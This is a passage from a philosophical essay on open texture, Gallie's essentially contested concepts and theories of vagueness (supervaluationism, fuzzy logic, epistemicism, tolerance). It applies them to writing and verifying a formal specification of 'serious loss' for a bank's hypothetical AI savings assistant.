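Schauer's reply seems to succeed against Fuller's claim about language, and Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisting Hart v. Fuller*, reports what looks like a strong consensus among legal theorists on Hart's side. The reply still leaves open what a judge should do with the sleeping passenger. One of Hart's possible answers is to let the passenger off by making an exception. In *The Concept of Law* he compares legal rules to the rule that people should keep their promises. Breaking a promise to visit a friend because someone else is dangerously ill does not show that there is no such rule. A rule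 that ends with "unless" is still a rule, even if nobody can complete the list of exceptions.

Schauer reports that Hart later conceded more, accepting in a 1983 preface that a legal system may use purpose or intention, instead of ordinary meaning, to separate core from penumbra. On Schauer's reading, Hart could still deny that every legal system has to do so.

Asking about a rule's purpose helps more in some cases than in others. Almost anyone who wrote the station rule would want the passenger left alone, so the answer there is clear. Purpose does not settle the case of the toy car, because the aim of keeping the park quiet does not determine how much quiet to give up for the children. Fuller partly acknowledges this when he says interpreters help to create the structure they are trying to discern in a statute. A specification that included its authors' purposes would therefore avoid some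 absurd results but still leave open choices the authors had never made.

### Schauer's defence of following the words

The other possibility is to fine the passenger. Schauer argues that people sometimes have to accept a bad result so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers cannot change a rule whenever they think they know better, since they may be mistaken. A legal system may produce better results overall if judges do not always aim at the best result in the case before them. He therefore thinks Hart went too far in holding that every rule is open to new exceptions. Schauer had already argued in *Formalism* (1988) that the language of a rule can restrict decision-makers and sometimes should.

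American courts sometimes follow a statute's words even when the consequences are serious. In one case, the Supreme Court enforced a deadline of "prior to December 31", although Congress had arguably meant to include the 31st. In another, it applied the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a less rigid position, "presumptive positivism", in which a limited set of legal rules has presumptive force, so decision-makers start from those rules but can depart from them.

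Schauer's argument is a good reason to want fixed definitions in software. If an AI system could set aside its safety rule whenever the rule's purpose seemed to require it, the rule would protect people only as far as the system's judgement was sound. But the argument is strongest when someone else can correct the rule, as Congress did when it amended the Endangered Species Act in 1978, the same year as the decision about the fish. A program that enforces the words will also apply them every time, even where an officer could decide to let a passenger sleep.

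### Two ideas under one name

Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann and credited him in an endnote, but Thornton argues that the two were writing about different phenomena and that Hart's idea is closer to ordinary vagueness in law. Thornton traces the confusion to the translation of *Porosität der Begriffe*, which left out "of concepts" and so made it easier to apply the phrase to things other than concepts, such as laws.

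Hart's examples largely support this. Bicycles and roller skates were familiar in 1958, so the council could have ruled on them when it wrote the ban, whereas nobody had thought of Waismann's gigantic cat. But Hart also discusses cases that the legislators did not foresee, so his idea covers both kinds.

Schauer points out that the law can be open even when its language is not. If a statute protected goldfinches and one of them exploded, as in Austin's example, lawyers would not know whether the word "goldfinch" still applied. They know that the word "sleep" applies to the sleeping passenger, and are unsure only whether the law should follow the wording.

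For formal definitions, the most important difference between Hart and Waismann is that Hart's account is partly about what is desirable. Waismann argued that people cannot define most empirical terms completely. Hart agreed that natural languages are open-textured, but added that people should not want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. An engineer who stipulates an exact meaning for "harm" may avoid Waismann's problem within her own formal language, but Hart would still object that she has decided questions before anyone could decide them well.

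## Gallie's account of concepts that are disputed without end

Hart and Fuller both assumed that a rule such as the ban on vehicles has easy cases, though they disagreed about why those cases are easy. With a word like "democracy", people disagree even about cases that one side considers the clearest. Some think that if the United States is not a democracy, nothing is. Others think it a poor example, because turnout is low or because it does too little to empower its worst-off citizens. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2002), in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, uses this disagreement to explain Gallie's term. On his reading, "essentially" means that the dispute is at the core of the concept and not only at its borders.

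Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, compares two remarks about a painting. Someone who says "This picture is painted in oils" may be wrong, because the painter used tempera, but everyone agrees on what would make the remark true. People who argue about whether the picture is a work of art often disagree about what would make it one. Gallie thought that no argument resolves some disputes of this kind, even though both sides support their positions with perfectly respectable arguments and evidence. Observers tend to dismiss endless disputes as a clash of interests or tastes, or as a symptom of metaphysical confusion, but he thought neither explanation fit these cases.

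### A championship without points

To show how this could happen, Gallie invents a championship. Several teams play a game somewhat like skittles, in which every player bowls at some objects. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. There are no points, seasons or referees. The champions are whichever team plays best, and another team may overtake them at any time.

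Each team has loyal supporters who try to win over the undecided. At any time one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone can agree that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions. They believe their team plays best, and they want other people to accept their way of judging play, not just to become the majority.

Gallie doubts that a scoring system could work here, because someone would first have to decide how much speed is worth compared with direction, which is what the supporters disagree about.

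### The seven conditions

Gallie sets out seven conditions, which he illustrates with the championship and then with art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit someone with a valued achievement. To call a country democratic is usually to praise it.
2. The achievement is internally complex. It has several parts, although people value it as a whole. Nobody can bowl with speed alone and no direction.
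3. People can describe the achievement in various ways by ranking its parts differently. Democracy may mean mainly that a majority can choose and remove governments, that all citizens can attain political office on equal terms, or that they take a continuous part in politics at every level.
4. The achievement is open, so changing circumstances can modify it in ways that nobody can predict or prescribe. The fast bowlers may have to adapt to bad light, and their supporters may then admire what speed can do when everything is against it.
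5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of the criteria those others apply. Gallie describes this as using the concept both aggressively and defensively.
6. The rival uses derive from an exemplar whose authority all the parties accept. In the championship this is an original team, or a succession of teams, whose way of playing everyone tries to continue.
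7. It is plausible that competition between the rivals sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow. The fast bowlers might never have become so good if they had not been trying to win supporters from the accurate ones.

In a footnote, Gallie sketches why he thinks the first four conditions are all necessary. If a complex concept only classified facts, it would usually be absurd to insist on one way of ranking its parts. If the concept also expresses praise, people have a reason to insist. Experience might still show that everyone prefers one ranking, but if the achievement is open, new circumstances may reveal merits in a team that nobody had noticed.

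The openness condition resembles Waismann's open texture because in both cases past use of a word does not settle its future use. But open texture need not lead to lasting disputes, since nobody's idea of a good life depends on whether chemists call a radiating metal gold.

Gallie added the exemplar and the benefits of competition to meet the objection that such disputes may rest on confusion. One team may be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they may only seem to disagree because both call this "playing the game best". Gallie accepts that people should always check for such confusion, but replies that the teams are contesting the same title if each developed its style by imitating the same original players. The benefits of competition then give them a reason to go on contesting it.

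Gallie sets strict limits on this defence. It would not hold if the dispute frustrated the activity that the word was supposed to encourage, or if the dispute did too much harm. For example, players and supporters might neglect their proper business until they were poor, or split into savage political factions.

### Genuine disputes that nobody wins

Gallie claims that no general principle for deciding which use of a contested concept is best could win everyone's agreement. He does not claim that every use is equally good. In science, researchers share methods for choosing between hypotheses, even if nobody has fully stated those methods, and most theories eventually suffer a definite defeat. Gallie thinks that this never happens to conceptions of art or democracy.

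Gallie still thinks that arguments about these concepts can be better or worse. Suppose a wavering supporter of one team sees a rival team's performance bring out something he had always admired in the original players, and he changes sides. His friends see the same performance and stay loyal, but they are a little shaken and now expect their own team to match it. Gallie says that even the unconverted could recognise the performance's logical force. It justified the waverer's change of mind, given what he already valued, whereas he might have had no such justification if the noise of the crowd had won him over.

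This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people who cannot agree must be expressing mere preferences. Gallie's evidence that such disputes are endless is weaker. Discussing the Christian life, he admits that his other conditions make it extremely likely, but not logically certain, that believers will go on contesting the phrase. The openness condition shows only that a losing side might recover, not that it will. Some conceptions have lost almost all their support. Few people now defend a conception of democracy that denies women the vote, though many once did. Gallie's thesis can still hold if enough respectable rivals remain, but it is then a prediction about those rivals, which he has not proved.

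### Concept and conception

Later philosophers usually discuss such disputes by distinguishing a concept from the conceptions of it. John Rawls writes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people disagree about which principles should govern society, but they agree that some principles are needed to assign basic rights and duties and to divide the benefits and burdens of cooperation. Each set of principles is a conception of justice, and the role that all the conceptions share specifies the concept. Hart had noticed a similar structure in 1961. "Treat like cases alike" is a constant part of justice, but the criteria for likeness vary.

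Ronald Dworkin gave the distinction a practical use in a 1972 article in The New York Review of Books. He imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. If one of them later persuades him that something he had considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left the children responsible for developing a conception of it. If he had instead told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception, making his own theory part of the instruction.

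Dworkin uses this to interpret the US Constitution's ban on "cruel" punishments. He reads it as an appeal to the concept of cruelty, so judges have to work out for themselves whether the death penalty is cruel, even though nobody questioned it when the ban was adopted. He adds that making such clauses more detailed would turn them into a different kind of instruction, not a more precise one, because they would then give somebody's answer instead of leaving the question open.

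A formal specification of harm or fairness is a conception in this sense, so it too answers a question that the word alone leaves open.

None of this commits Rawls or Dworkin to Gallie's thesis. People can hold different conceptions and later find out that one conception is correct, and Dworkin says that an appeal to fairness assumes some conceptions are better than others. He also supposes that people who share the concept agree on many standard cases, which they use to test the controversial ones. Gallie requires a common exemplar instead. Two churches can look back to the life of Jesus and still disagree about which living people are clear examples of a Christian life.

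### Whether the rivals share a concept

The most thorough study of Gallie's thesis is Pennanen's dissertation, *Essentially Contested Concepts* (2021). Pennanen thinks that Gallie's unclear writing led readers to interpret him in conflicting ways, and that attempts to show that essentially contested concepts exist have arguably failed.

The shared exemplar is a particular weakness of Gallie's account. It works well for Christianity, but Gallie concedes that art has had several independent traditions, so critics share no single exemplar. For democracy he offers a long and vague tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. He names no exemplar for social justice, which he thinks people describe in only two ways, one based on rewarding merit and the other on cooperating so that everyone who contributes has the means for a decent life.

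If the rivals share no exemplar, perhaps they are talking about different things. One way to find out is to restate their dispute without the disputed word. Two of the bank's advisers disagreed about whether the savings assistant had harmed its customer. The bank could instead ask them whether she is worse off than she would have been with no assistant, and whether she is worse off than she would have been with the plain table. The advisers may well agree that the first answer is no and the second is yes. If that satisfies them both, their dispute was only about a word. But they will probably go on arguing about whether the bank should change the assistant or owes the customer an apology.

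This supports Gallie, because it shows that the advisers genuinely disagreed. But the argument continues without the word "harm", which suggests that he looked for the source of the disagreement in the wrong place. Pennanen reaches a compatible conclusion. He argues that a concept is essentially contestable because people use it to persuade one another when they reasonably disagree about a decision, not because the concept has a special structure. He also argues that some of Gallie's conditions concern a word's meaning, while others concern how people use it.

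### Relativism and the word "essentially"

The political philosopher John Gray asked in 1983 whether something was wrong with the idea of a contest that nobody can win or lose. Anyone who argues about democracy believes her own account is right. If she also accepts Gallie's thesis, she seems to believe that the argument has no right answer.

Waldron replies that someone arguing about democracy can give up the hope of converting all her opponents without giving up her position. She can realistically hope that people will understand democracy better because she took part. This seems right, because Gallie needs only the claim that no party can prove its case to every reasonable opponent. That claim is easy to confuse with the claim that no party is correct, which does not follow from it. Contested concepts also rule some things out. Waldron points out that nobody could seriously describe democracy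 as a living animal.

A more damaging complaint is that the label has become too easy to apply. Waldron searched a legal database and found that authors had called more than forty concepts essentially contested, including bankruptcy, motherhood, prostitution and harm, with little discussion of Gallie. Many of these authors seem to have meant only that people argue fiercely about the word. In 1979 Barry Clarke had distinguished calling a concept contested, which describes the dispute, from calling it contestable, which attributes the dispute to something in the concept itself. "Essentially" therefore adds something only if the writer can identify the features responsible and show that they would still produce disagreement among well-informed, careful people.

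### The rule of law in Florida

Waldron's own case shows the value of using the label more carefully. During the Florida recounts after the 2000 presidential election, almost everyone appealed to the rule of law. Some said an official respected it by using discretion the law gave her, while others said she undermined it because she was a partisan. Some thought counters could lawfully look for "the intention of the voter", while others wanted a definite rule about partly punched ballots. People also disagreed about whether a candidate who kept going to court was honouring the rule of law or weakening it.

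The political theorist Judith Shklar had already suggested that ideological abuse and overuse had made the phrase "the rule of law" meaningless. Waldron disagrees, because he thinks the phrase never had a clear meaning to lose. The two sides in Florida were repeating an argument more than 2,000 years old. Aristotle wanted general rules to settle as much as possible in advance, but for hard cases he wanted the law to appoint well-trained people and trust their judgement.

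Waldron also does not count every difference as contestation. Lon Fuller listed eight requirements of a sound legal system, for example that officials publish the laws and do not apply them retroactively. Other philosophers have produced other lists, but Waldron treats the differences as details within more or less the same conception. The deeper dispute is about whether laws can ever really rule instead of people, and how. He doubts that the rule of law has an exemplar. He calls it a "solution-concept" because the parties share an unsolved problem and their conceptions are proposals for solving it.

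Gallie also explains why philosophers rarely manage to replace a contested term with a precise technical one. People keep using the ordinary word, and philosophers propose different precise versions of it, so they end up about as divided as everyone else. Engineers who publish competing formal definitions of harm or fairness could easily end up divided in the same way.

Waldron is less convincing on the benefits of competition. In *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021), he maintains that we can use the ideal better than if we had inherited an undisputed definition. But his evidence in the earlier article is mainly a story of how someone might adopt a more thoughtful view after listening to an opponent, and he admits there that disputes sometimes make matters worse.

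### Fairness, manipulation and harm

Gallie discussed social justice, which is close to fairness, but he did not discuss manipulation or harm. The verdicts in the table are a new application of his conditions and are not his own.

| Gallie's condition | Fairness | Manipulation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a valued achievement | Yes. To call a decision fair is to praise it | No. The word usually condemns | No. The word reports something bad |
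| Internally complex | Yes. Merit, need, equal treatment and procedure all matter | Yes. Deception, pressure and the use of a weakness can all play a part | Often. An injury may involve pain, lost income and lost opportunities |
| Variously describable | Yes. People rank merit and need differently | Yes. Some stress the method and others the motive | Yes, in hard cases. People also compare the victim's position with different alternatives |
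| Open to revision | Yes | Yes. Software agents are a new kind of target | Yes. Chatbots that imitate the dead are a new kind of case |
| Used with awareness of rivals | Usually, in arguments about policy | Sometimes. Many accusers assume the meaning is obvious | Mostly among lawyers and philosophers |
| Derived from a shared exemplar | Doubtful. "Treat like cases alike" is a formula, not an achievement | No obvious exemplar | No obvious exemplar, though people agree on many clear cases |
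| Improved by the competition | Plausible. Critics may notice unfairness that one standard misses | Possible, but only as better understanding of a wrong | Possible, in the same way |

Fairness meets most of Gallie's conditions, and it may meet them all if a shared problem can replace the exemplar. Everyone who argues about fairness shares the problem of how to divide benefits and burdens among people with competing claims. Researchers have given several conceptions of fairness exact mathematical definitions and found that some of them conflict, so making one conception precise does not eliminate its rivals.

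Manipulation and harm fit Gallie's account less well, because he wrote about achievements that people try to continue and improve, and manipulation and harm are not achievements of that kind. The political theorist Michael Freeden thinks Gallie was wrong to leave out words for things we condemn. Including them is reasonable, but it also requires changing the last two conditions. The rivals would have to share a set of recognised wrongs instead of an exemplar, and the competition would have to make people better at recognising and preventing those wrongs.

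With that change, manipulation comes fairly close to fitting Gallie's account. Its critics share the problem of telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and they offer rival accounts of the difference. Harm fits less well because its core is less disputed. People who disagree about the savings assistant can agree on the clear cases of harm and still differ over which theory explains them and what it implies for other cases. This is closer to Dworkin's picture of one concept with many agreed examples and several conceptions than to Waldron's picture of a dispute about the core.

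### Lasting reasonable disagreement

For most practical purposes, it is enough to make a weaker claim than Gallie's, namely that well-informed people will probably go on disagreeing about what counts as harm, manipulation or fairness, that they have respectable reasons for doing so, and that further facts alone will not resolve the disagreement. This claim does not require an exemplar, proof that the dispute is endless, or the assumption that the dispute does any good.

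Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, takes a similar approach to "artificial general intelligence", noting that the term meets several of Gallie's conditions and leaving open whether the parties share an exemplar. The article relies only on the prediction that more evidence about what AI systems can do will not end the dispute by itself. In one of its examples, researchers claimed in 2023 to have seen "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model. People largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether that counted as general intelligence.

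The weaker claim has consequences for anyone who writes a specification. A company that proves its system harmless under one conception of harm has not shown that critics with a different conception are mistaken, and they can accept every step of the proof and still object. The company also has to give moral or political reasons for its choice of conception, since it can't derive that choice from a dictionary or from mathematics. Because Gallie's waverer changed his mind for good reasons, the company should expect that it may sometimes have good reasons to change its own.

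But lasting disagreement does not show that formal definition is impossible. The fast bowlers could write an exact points system for speed, and it would be a good definition of what they admire. Lasting disagreement also does not rule out choosing between the competing uses. Gallie notes that life often prevents people from staying uncommitted, as it does for the bank, which has to send its customer something.

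Sometimes the assistant can send something that several parties accept. If every customer got the plain table, all three advisers could probably agree that the assistant was neither harming nor manipulating anyone. The manager might still call this unfair to the customers who would have saved more with a different presentation.

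## Verifying a property that comes in degrees

Vagueness is a milder obstacle than the lasting disputes Gallie described. People can agree that the amount of money a customer loses is what matters, and still be unsure how large a serious loss is. Suppose the bank lets its savings assistant invest customers' money and wants a proof that the assistant never causes a serious loss. The bank can measure every loss to the penny, but "serious" has borderline cases, and somebody has to decide how the verifier should treat them.

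### The sorites paradox

Borderline cases give rise to a puzzle usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. Philosophers call it the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, because the original version concerned how many grains make a heap. Applied to losses, it goes like this:

1. A loss of £1 is not serious.
2. For every whole number n, if a loss of £n is not serious, then a loss of £(n + 1) is not serious.
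3. Therefore a loss of £100,000 is not serious.

The second premise seems true because one more pound could hardly turn a minor loss into a serious one. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). But the premise implies that if losing £1 is not serious, then losing £100,000 is not serious either, which nobody believes. The logician George Boolos was puzzled that people overlook such obvious counterexamples, according to the same encyclopedia's *Vagueness*.

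Most philosophers therefore reject the second premise. In classical logic, rejecting it means accepting that for some n, a loss of £n is not serious and a loss of £(n + 1) is. That looks like a sharp line, and vague words do not seem to have one. Theories of vagueness differ mainly over how to explain this line or avoid it, and each suggests something different for a verifier to prove.

An engineer may start by setting a threshold, as with "frequent" mentions of poverty, and prove that no loss reaches, say, £500. But that proof would only cover losses of £500 or more, and a customer who loses £480 may reasonably feel that the bank has broken its promise. The engineer's approach is similar to the attitude of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who saw vagueness as a defect that an ideal language would not have. W. V. O. Quine agreed that a simple logic was worth the loss of vague words.

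### Proving safety on every precisification

Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every permissible way of making its words completely precise. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism and each of these ways a precisification. If a sentence is true on some precisifications and false on others, Fine counts it as neither true nor false.

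Suppose there are three precisifications of "serious loss", which count a loss as serious from £200, from £500 or from £1,000. The bank considers two caps on the total a customer can lose:

| Proven cap on the loss | Line at £200 | Line at £500 | Line at £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| £400 | Not safe | Safe | Safe |

With a cap of £150, the bank can claim without qualification that the assistant never causes a serious loss. With a cap of £400 it cannot, because the cap is safe on only two of the three precisifications. The general condition that the verifier has to prove is:

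```
for every run r and every permissible line T:   loss(r) < T
```

Verifying the property for every permissible line takes little extra work. Lowering the line can only make more losses count as serious, so the verifier needs to check only the lowest permissible line. When a word depends on several scales at once, there may be no single strictest precisification, and the verifier would have to check more than one.

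Fine argues for his view mainly from logical connections between borderline statements, which he calls penumbral connections. He imagines a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no permissible way of drawing the boundary puts the blob on both sides.

The bank's software would need to preserve similar connections. If the bank calls every loss that is not serious "minor", then "minor" must end where "serious" begins, wherever that line is drawn. A verifier that varied the two boundaries separately might end "minor" at £200 and start "serious" at £500. It would then report that a £300 loss was neither, although no permissible interpretation of the bank's policy allows this.

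Supervaluationism keeps the theorems of classical logic, so "the loss is serious or it is not" is true even for a £400 loss. But it also makes it true that there is a smallest serious loss, though it is not true of any particular amount that it is the smallest. Fine explains that every precisification has a smallest serious loss, but the amount changes from one to the next. Critics find it strange that an existence claim can be true without a particular example. The bank's engineers could face this problem in practice if a verifier proved that there is a smallest serious loss but could not identify the amount.

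Some ordinary methods of proof also fail if the specification language includes the word "definitely", meaning "on every precisification". Once we have established that a loss is not serious, we can infer that it is definitely not serious. Normally, if we can infer B from A, we can assert "if A then B". But "if a £400 loss is not serious, it is definitely not serious" is not true. With the line at £500, the first half holds but the second does not, because other precisifications count the loss as serious. Programmers who add "definitely" to an existing proof tool would therefore have to restrict some of its rules.

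### A verifier with a third answer

Another approach gives borderline statements a third value, "undetermined", and extends the rules for "and", "or" and "not" to cover it. In the most popular version, by the logician Stephen Kleene, "A and B" is true if both parts are true, false if at least one part is false, and undetermined otherwise. The sorites argument fails because some steps in the middle of the series are undetermined rather than true.

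A verifier based on this logic would return "true" for "a £150 loss is not serious" and "undetermined" for "a £400 loss is not serious". The bank could then block the investment or refer it to staff. An "undetermined" result is more informative than a simple failure because it distinguishes a debatable cap from one that is clearly too high.

Fine objects that such a logic leaves out penumbral connections. It makes "the blob is pink and red" undetermined because both parts are undetermined, but the sentence should be false. If the rule instead made a conjunction of two undetermined parts false, "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" would be false, when it should be as undetermined as "the blob is pink". No rule based only on the values of the parts gives the right result in both cases.

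Computer scientists already use three values in some forms of model checking, a method in which a program examines every state that a model of a system can reach. The third value means that the model omits a fact needed to determine whether the property holds. Engineers can usually add the missing detail and run the checker again. More detail would not help with the £400 loss, since everyone knows its exact size.

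The two subjects share a technical problem, though. A simple three-valued checker works out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts, so it can return "unknown" for "p or not p". A more thorough checker tests whether the statement has the same value however the missing facts are filled in. This is Fine's method applied to incomplete models, and it generally takes more computation.

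### Degrees of truth

On degree theories, the best-known family of which is fuzzy logic, a borderline statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Degrees seem natural for words like "serious", because if one loss is worse than another, calling the worse one serious is plausibly closer to the truth.

Suppose the degree to which a loss is serious is 0 up to £200 and 1 from £1,000, and rises in a straight line in between:

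```
degree of "a loss of £x is serious"  =  (x − 200) / 800     for x from 200 to 1,000
```

A £400 loss is then serious to degree 200/800, or 0.25. The bank could ask the verifier to prove that no loss is serious to a degree above, say, 0.1, which would mean that no loss exceeds £280.

In the usual min-max version of fuzzy logic, "not A" has 1 minus the degree of A, "A and B" has the lower of the two degrees, and "A or B" has the higher. "The £400 loss is not serious" has degree 0.75, so "the loss is serious or it is not" also gets 0.75, although it seems completely true, and "the loss is serious and it is not" gets 0.25, although it seems completely false.

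Fine's objection also applies when the bank compares customers. Suppose one customer loses £400, which is serious to degree 0.25, and another loses £500, which is serious to degree 0.375 and not serious to degree 0.625. The statement "the £400 loss is serious and the £500 loss is not" then gets 0.25, the lower of 0.25 and 0.625. But it should get 0, because no cutoff makes the smaller loss serious and the larger one not. A verifier that uses these rules could therefore report a partial violation of a rule that no possible outcome breaks.

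Dorothy Edgington's degree theory avoids this problem. In her theory, the degree of a compound statement does not depend only on the degrees of its parts, and classical logic is preserved. Other objections apply more widely. A defender of degrees has to explain what a degree of truth is, and to justify giving a £400 loss 0.25 instead of 0.3. Degree theories also seem to replace one artificially sharp line with infinitely many, which Mark Sainsbury criticised as iterating a bad idea.

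### An unknown sharp line

Epistemicists think vagueness is a kind of ignorance. According to Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, losses become serious at an exact amount, and the way speakers use the word "serious" determines that amount. He thinks we cannot find out what it is, because we don't know the complete pattern of use or how that pattern determines the amount.

A verifier can model this most naturally with probability. If the line is equally likely to be anywhere between £200 and £1,000, a £400 loss is serious with probability 0.25 again, the chance that the line is at or below £400. But "the loss is serious or it is not" has probability 1, because one or the other is true wherever the line is. "The £400 loss is serious and the £500 loss is not" has probability 0.

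| Theory | "A £400 loss is serious" | "It is serious or it is not" | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | True | The loss is below every permissible line |
| Three-valued logic | Undetermined | Undetermined | "Not serious" is true, not merely undetermined |
| Min-max fuzzy logic | 0.25 | 0.75 | The degree of "serious" stays under a chosen limit |
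| Unknown line, uniform probability | 0.25 | 1 | The probability of "serious" stays under a chosen limit |

Probability can also explain where the sorites argument goes wrong. If the line is equally likely to lie at any of the 800 whole-pound amounts from £201 to £1,000, then each step of the argument in that range is true with probability 799/800. Rounding that up to 1 introduces only a small error at each step, but the chances of error add up to 1 over the 800 steps, so one step is certain to be false.

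Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary speakers have fixed an exact line without anyone noticing, and even epistemicists admit that the view is counterintuitive. An engineer who doesn't believe in the line can still use the probabilities to represent how widely people's judgements differ. She would still have to justify the numbers, because epistemicism does not imply that every amount between £200 and £1,000 is equally likely, and a different distribution would permit a different cap.

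Combining this probability with ordinary risk is also dangerous. A guaranteed loss of £400 has a 25% probability of being serious. An investment that loses £1,500 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise also has a 25% probability of producing a serious loss. A verifier given only the number 0.25 treats these alike, even though the first customer is sure to suffer a debatably serious loss and the second has a one-in-four chance of an undeniably serious one. The bank should keep the two figures separate, since better investments can reduce the risk of a loss but not the doubt about whether a given loss counts as serious.

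Williamson argues that someone who knows that a vague word applies in one case must also be right about neighbouring cases, since otherwise she was only lucky. So if the bank wants to know that its cap is safe, and not just guess correctly, it should set the cap some distance below the doubtful region. In practice, this is close to the supervaluationist's advice.

### Strict and tolerant truth

Pablo Cobreros, David Ripley and others have tried to keep the principle of tolerance by distinguishing two standards of truth, strict and tolerant. For example, suppose the line for a serious loss is at £500 and people ignore differences of up to £50. A loss is strictly not serious if every loss within £50 of it is below the line, and tolerantly not serious if at least one loss within £50 of it is below the line. So losses under £450 are strictly not serious, and losses under £550 are tolerantly not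 serious.

An argument is valid in this system if strictly true premises always lead to a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. If a £440 loss is strictly not serious, we can infer that a £480 loss is tolerantly not serious. But we can't use that conclusion as a premise in the next step, because we have shown only that it is tolerantly true, so the whole sorites is invalid even though each step is valid.

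The bank should require the result it publishes to be strictly true, which would mean keeping losses under £450. The theory also gives engineers a reason to record where they have used an approximation. If one team proves that the assistant's behaviour is "close enough" to safe, another team should not treat it as fully safe and add another approximation. But the logic restricts feeding the conclusion of one step into the next, which is how verification tools routinely build long proofs. It also takes the size of the tolerance as given, so the choice of £50 is as arbitrary as the choice of £500.

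Other theories are less useful to a verifier. Some contextualists think that the line moves with a speaker's interests, so that it is never at the point she is considering, but a proof has to keep the line fixed throughout. Diana Raffman's multiple range theory holds that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places, even in a single context. This describes the bank's position well, because neither £500 nor £450 would be a mistake, but it gives the bank no further reason to choose either.

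### Measuring the margin

Engineers have a tool of their own for requirements that a system can satisfy by a wide or a narrow margin. Signal temporal logic is a language for stating requirements about quantities that change over time, such as "the loss always stays below £200 this year". Besides saying whether a run satisfies a requirement, it has a second interpretation that gives a number, called the robustness margin. If x(t) is the loss at time t and T is the line, the main rules are:

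```
margin of "x < T" at time t         =  T − x(t)
margin of "not A"                   =  −(margin of A)
margin of "A and B"                 =  the smaller of the two margins
margin of "A or B"                  =  the larger of the two margins
margin of "always A" over a period  =  the smallest margin of A during it
```

A run with a positive margin satisfies the requirement, and a run with a negative margin does not. If a customer's loss peaks at £150, a line at £200 gives a margin of £50. If the loss peaks at £400, lines at £200, £500 and £1,000 give margins of −£200, £100 and £600.

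The rules look like those of min-max fuzzy logic, but a margin is a distance in pounds, so nobody has to explain what a degree of truth is. Its sign still gives the ordinary yes-or-no answer. With the line at £500, the statement "the £400 loss is serious or it is not" has a margin of £100. This margin is correctly positive, but it ought to be unlimited, because the statement cannot be false.

The bank can also use the margin to work out how far it could move the line without changing the result. If the line is at £200 and a run has a margin of £50, the run is safe for any line above £150. If the bank can prove that every run has at least this margin, it has a supervaluationist proof for all those lines. Computing the margin of a few simulated runs is easier, but it establishes the margin only for those runs.

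### Ten small losses

All these methods can fail badly if the bank applies them to the wrong quantity. Suppose the verifier checks each investment separately and proves that none can lose more than £150. The assistant then makes ten investments, and each loses £150. Every investment passes, £50 below even the strictest line, but the customer has lost £1,500, which is serious on all three precisifications.

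No theory of vagueness prevents this, because none of the ten losses is a borderline case. Each is serious to degree 0, and the total is serious to degree 1. Knowing exactly where the line was would not help either, because the specification requires only that no single investment causes a serious loss, and the investments can meet that requirement while causing a serious loss together. Edgington gives a similar everyday example of a dieter who does not care about the difference that one chocolate will make to her weight.

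The fix is to add the running total to the model and require that it always stay below £200. After the first loss of £150, the assistant could make another investment only if its maximum possible loss was below £50. Alternatively, the bank could allow ten investments and cap the loss on each below £20.

But the bank then has to decide over what period to add up the losses, and whether a later gain cancels an earlier loss. If it starts a new total every month, the assistant could lose £150 in each of ten months. Other companies may also have verified their own products with a £150 cap, and no single company's model contains the customer's total losses. A precise line between serious and minor losses would not settle these questions, because they are about what to measure.

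### Vagueness about the borderline

The bank can prove its £150 cap safe on every permissible precisification only if it knows which precisifications are permissible. The lowest permissible line of £200 in the example was an assumption, and it is hard to see why drawing the line at £190 would misuse the word "serious" if drawing it at £200 does not. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "borderline case" itself has borderline cases.

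The notion of a permissible line leads to a second sorites paradox. If it is permissible to call a loss serious from £200, it seems permissible to do so from £199, and so on down to £1. If all those lines were permissible, the only loss cap that was safe under all of them would be zero, and the assistant could not make any risky investments. The three-valued verifier has a similar problem. It replaces the sharp line between serious and minor losses with two sharp lines, one on each side of the undetermined cases, and the ordinary use of "serious" doesn't support two sharp lines any better than one.

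Fine responds by adding further levels. If it is unclear which set of precisifications is the right one, we can consider every permissible set, then every permissible set of such sets, and so on. A statement is true if it holds however we draw the boundaries at every level. This theory is consistent, but somebody still has to say which choices are permissible at each level, so it does not give an engineer a number to put in the code. Michael Tye instead lets the language that describes the three values be vague as well. A verifier cannot do this, because it has to give every case it receives a definite classification.

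Some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, doubt that higher-order vagueness exists. Raffman points out that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders reply that people avoid the phrase because it is confusing, and that "borderline" passes the usual test for vagueness, since one can build a sorites argument with it. The defenders seem to have the better case, because people who agree that £200 is a debatable line would probably hesitate over whether £170 is one too.

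Higher-order vagueness is still often manageable in practice. A cap of £150 remains safe if the lowest permissible line turns out to be £190 or £170. The bank doesn't need to know exactly where the doubtful region begins if it stays well below it, although this means giving up some useful investments. This doesn't work if the bank also has a reason not to set the cap too low. Similarly, if a rule says the assistant must alert customers to serious losses and must not bother them about minor ones, setting the threshold for alerts too high or too low would break the rule.

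### Vague requirements in recent tools

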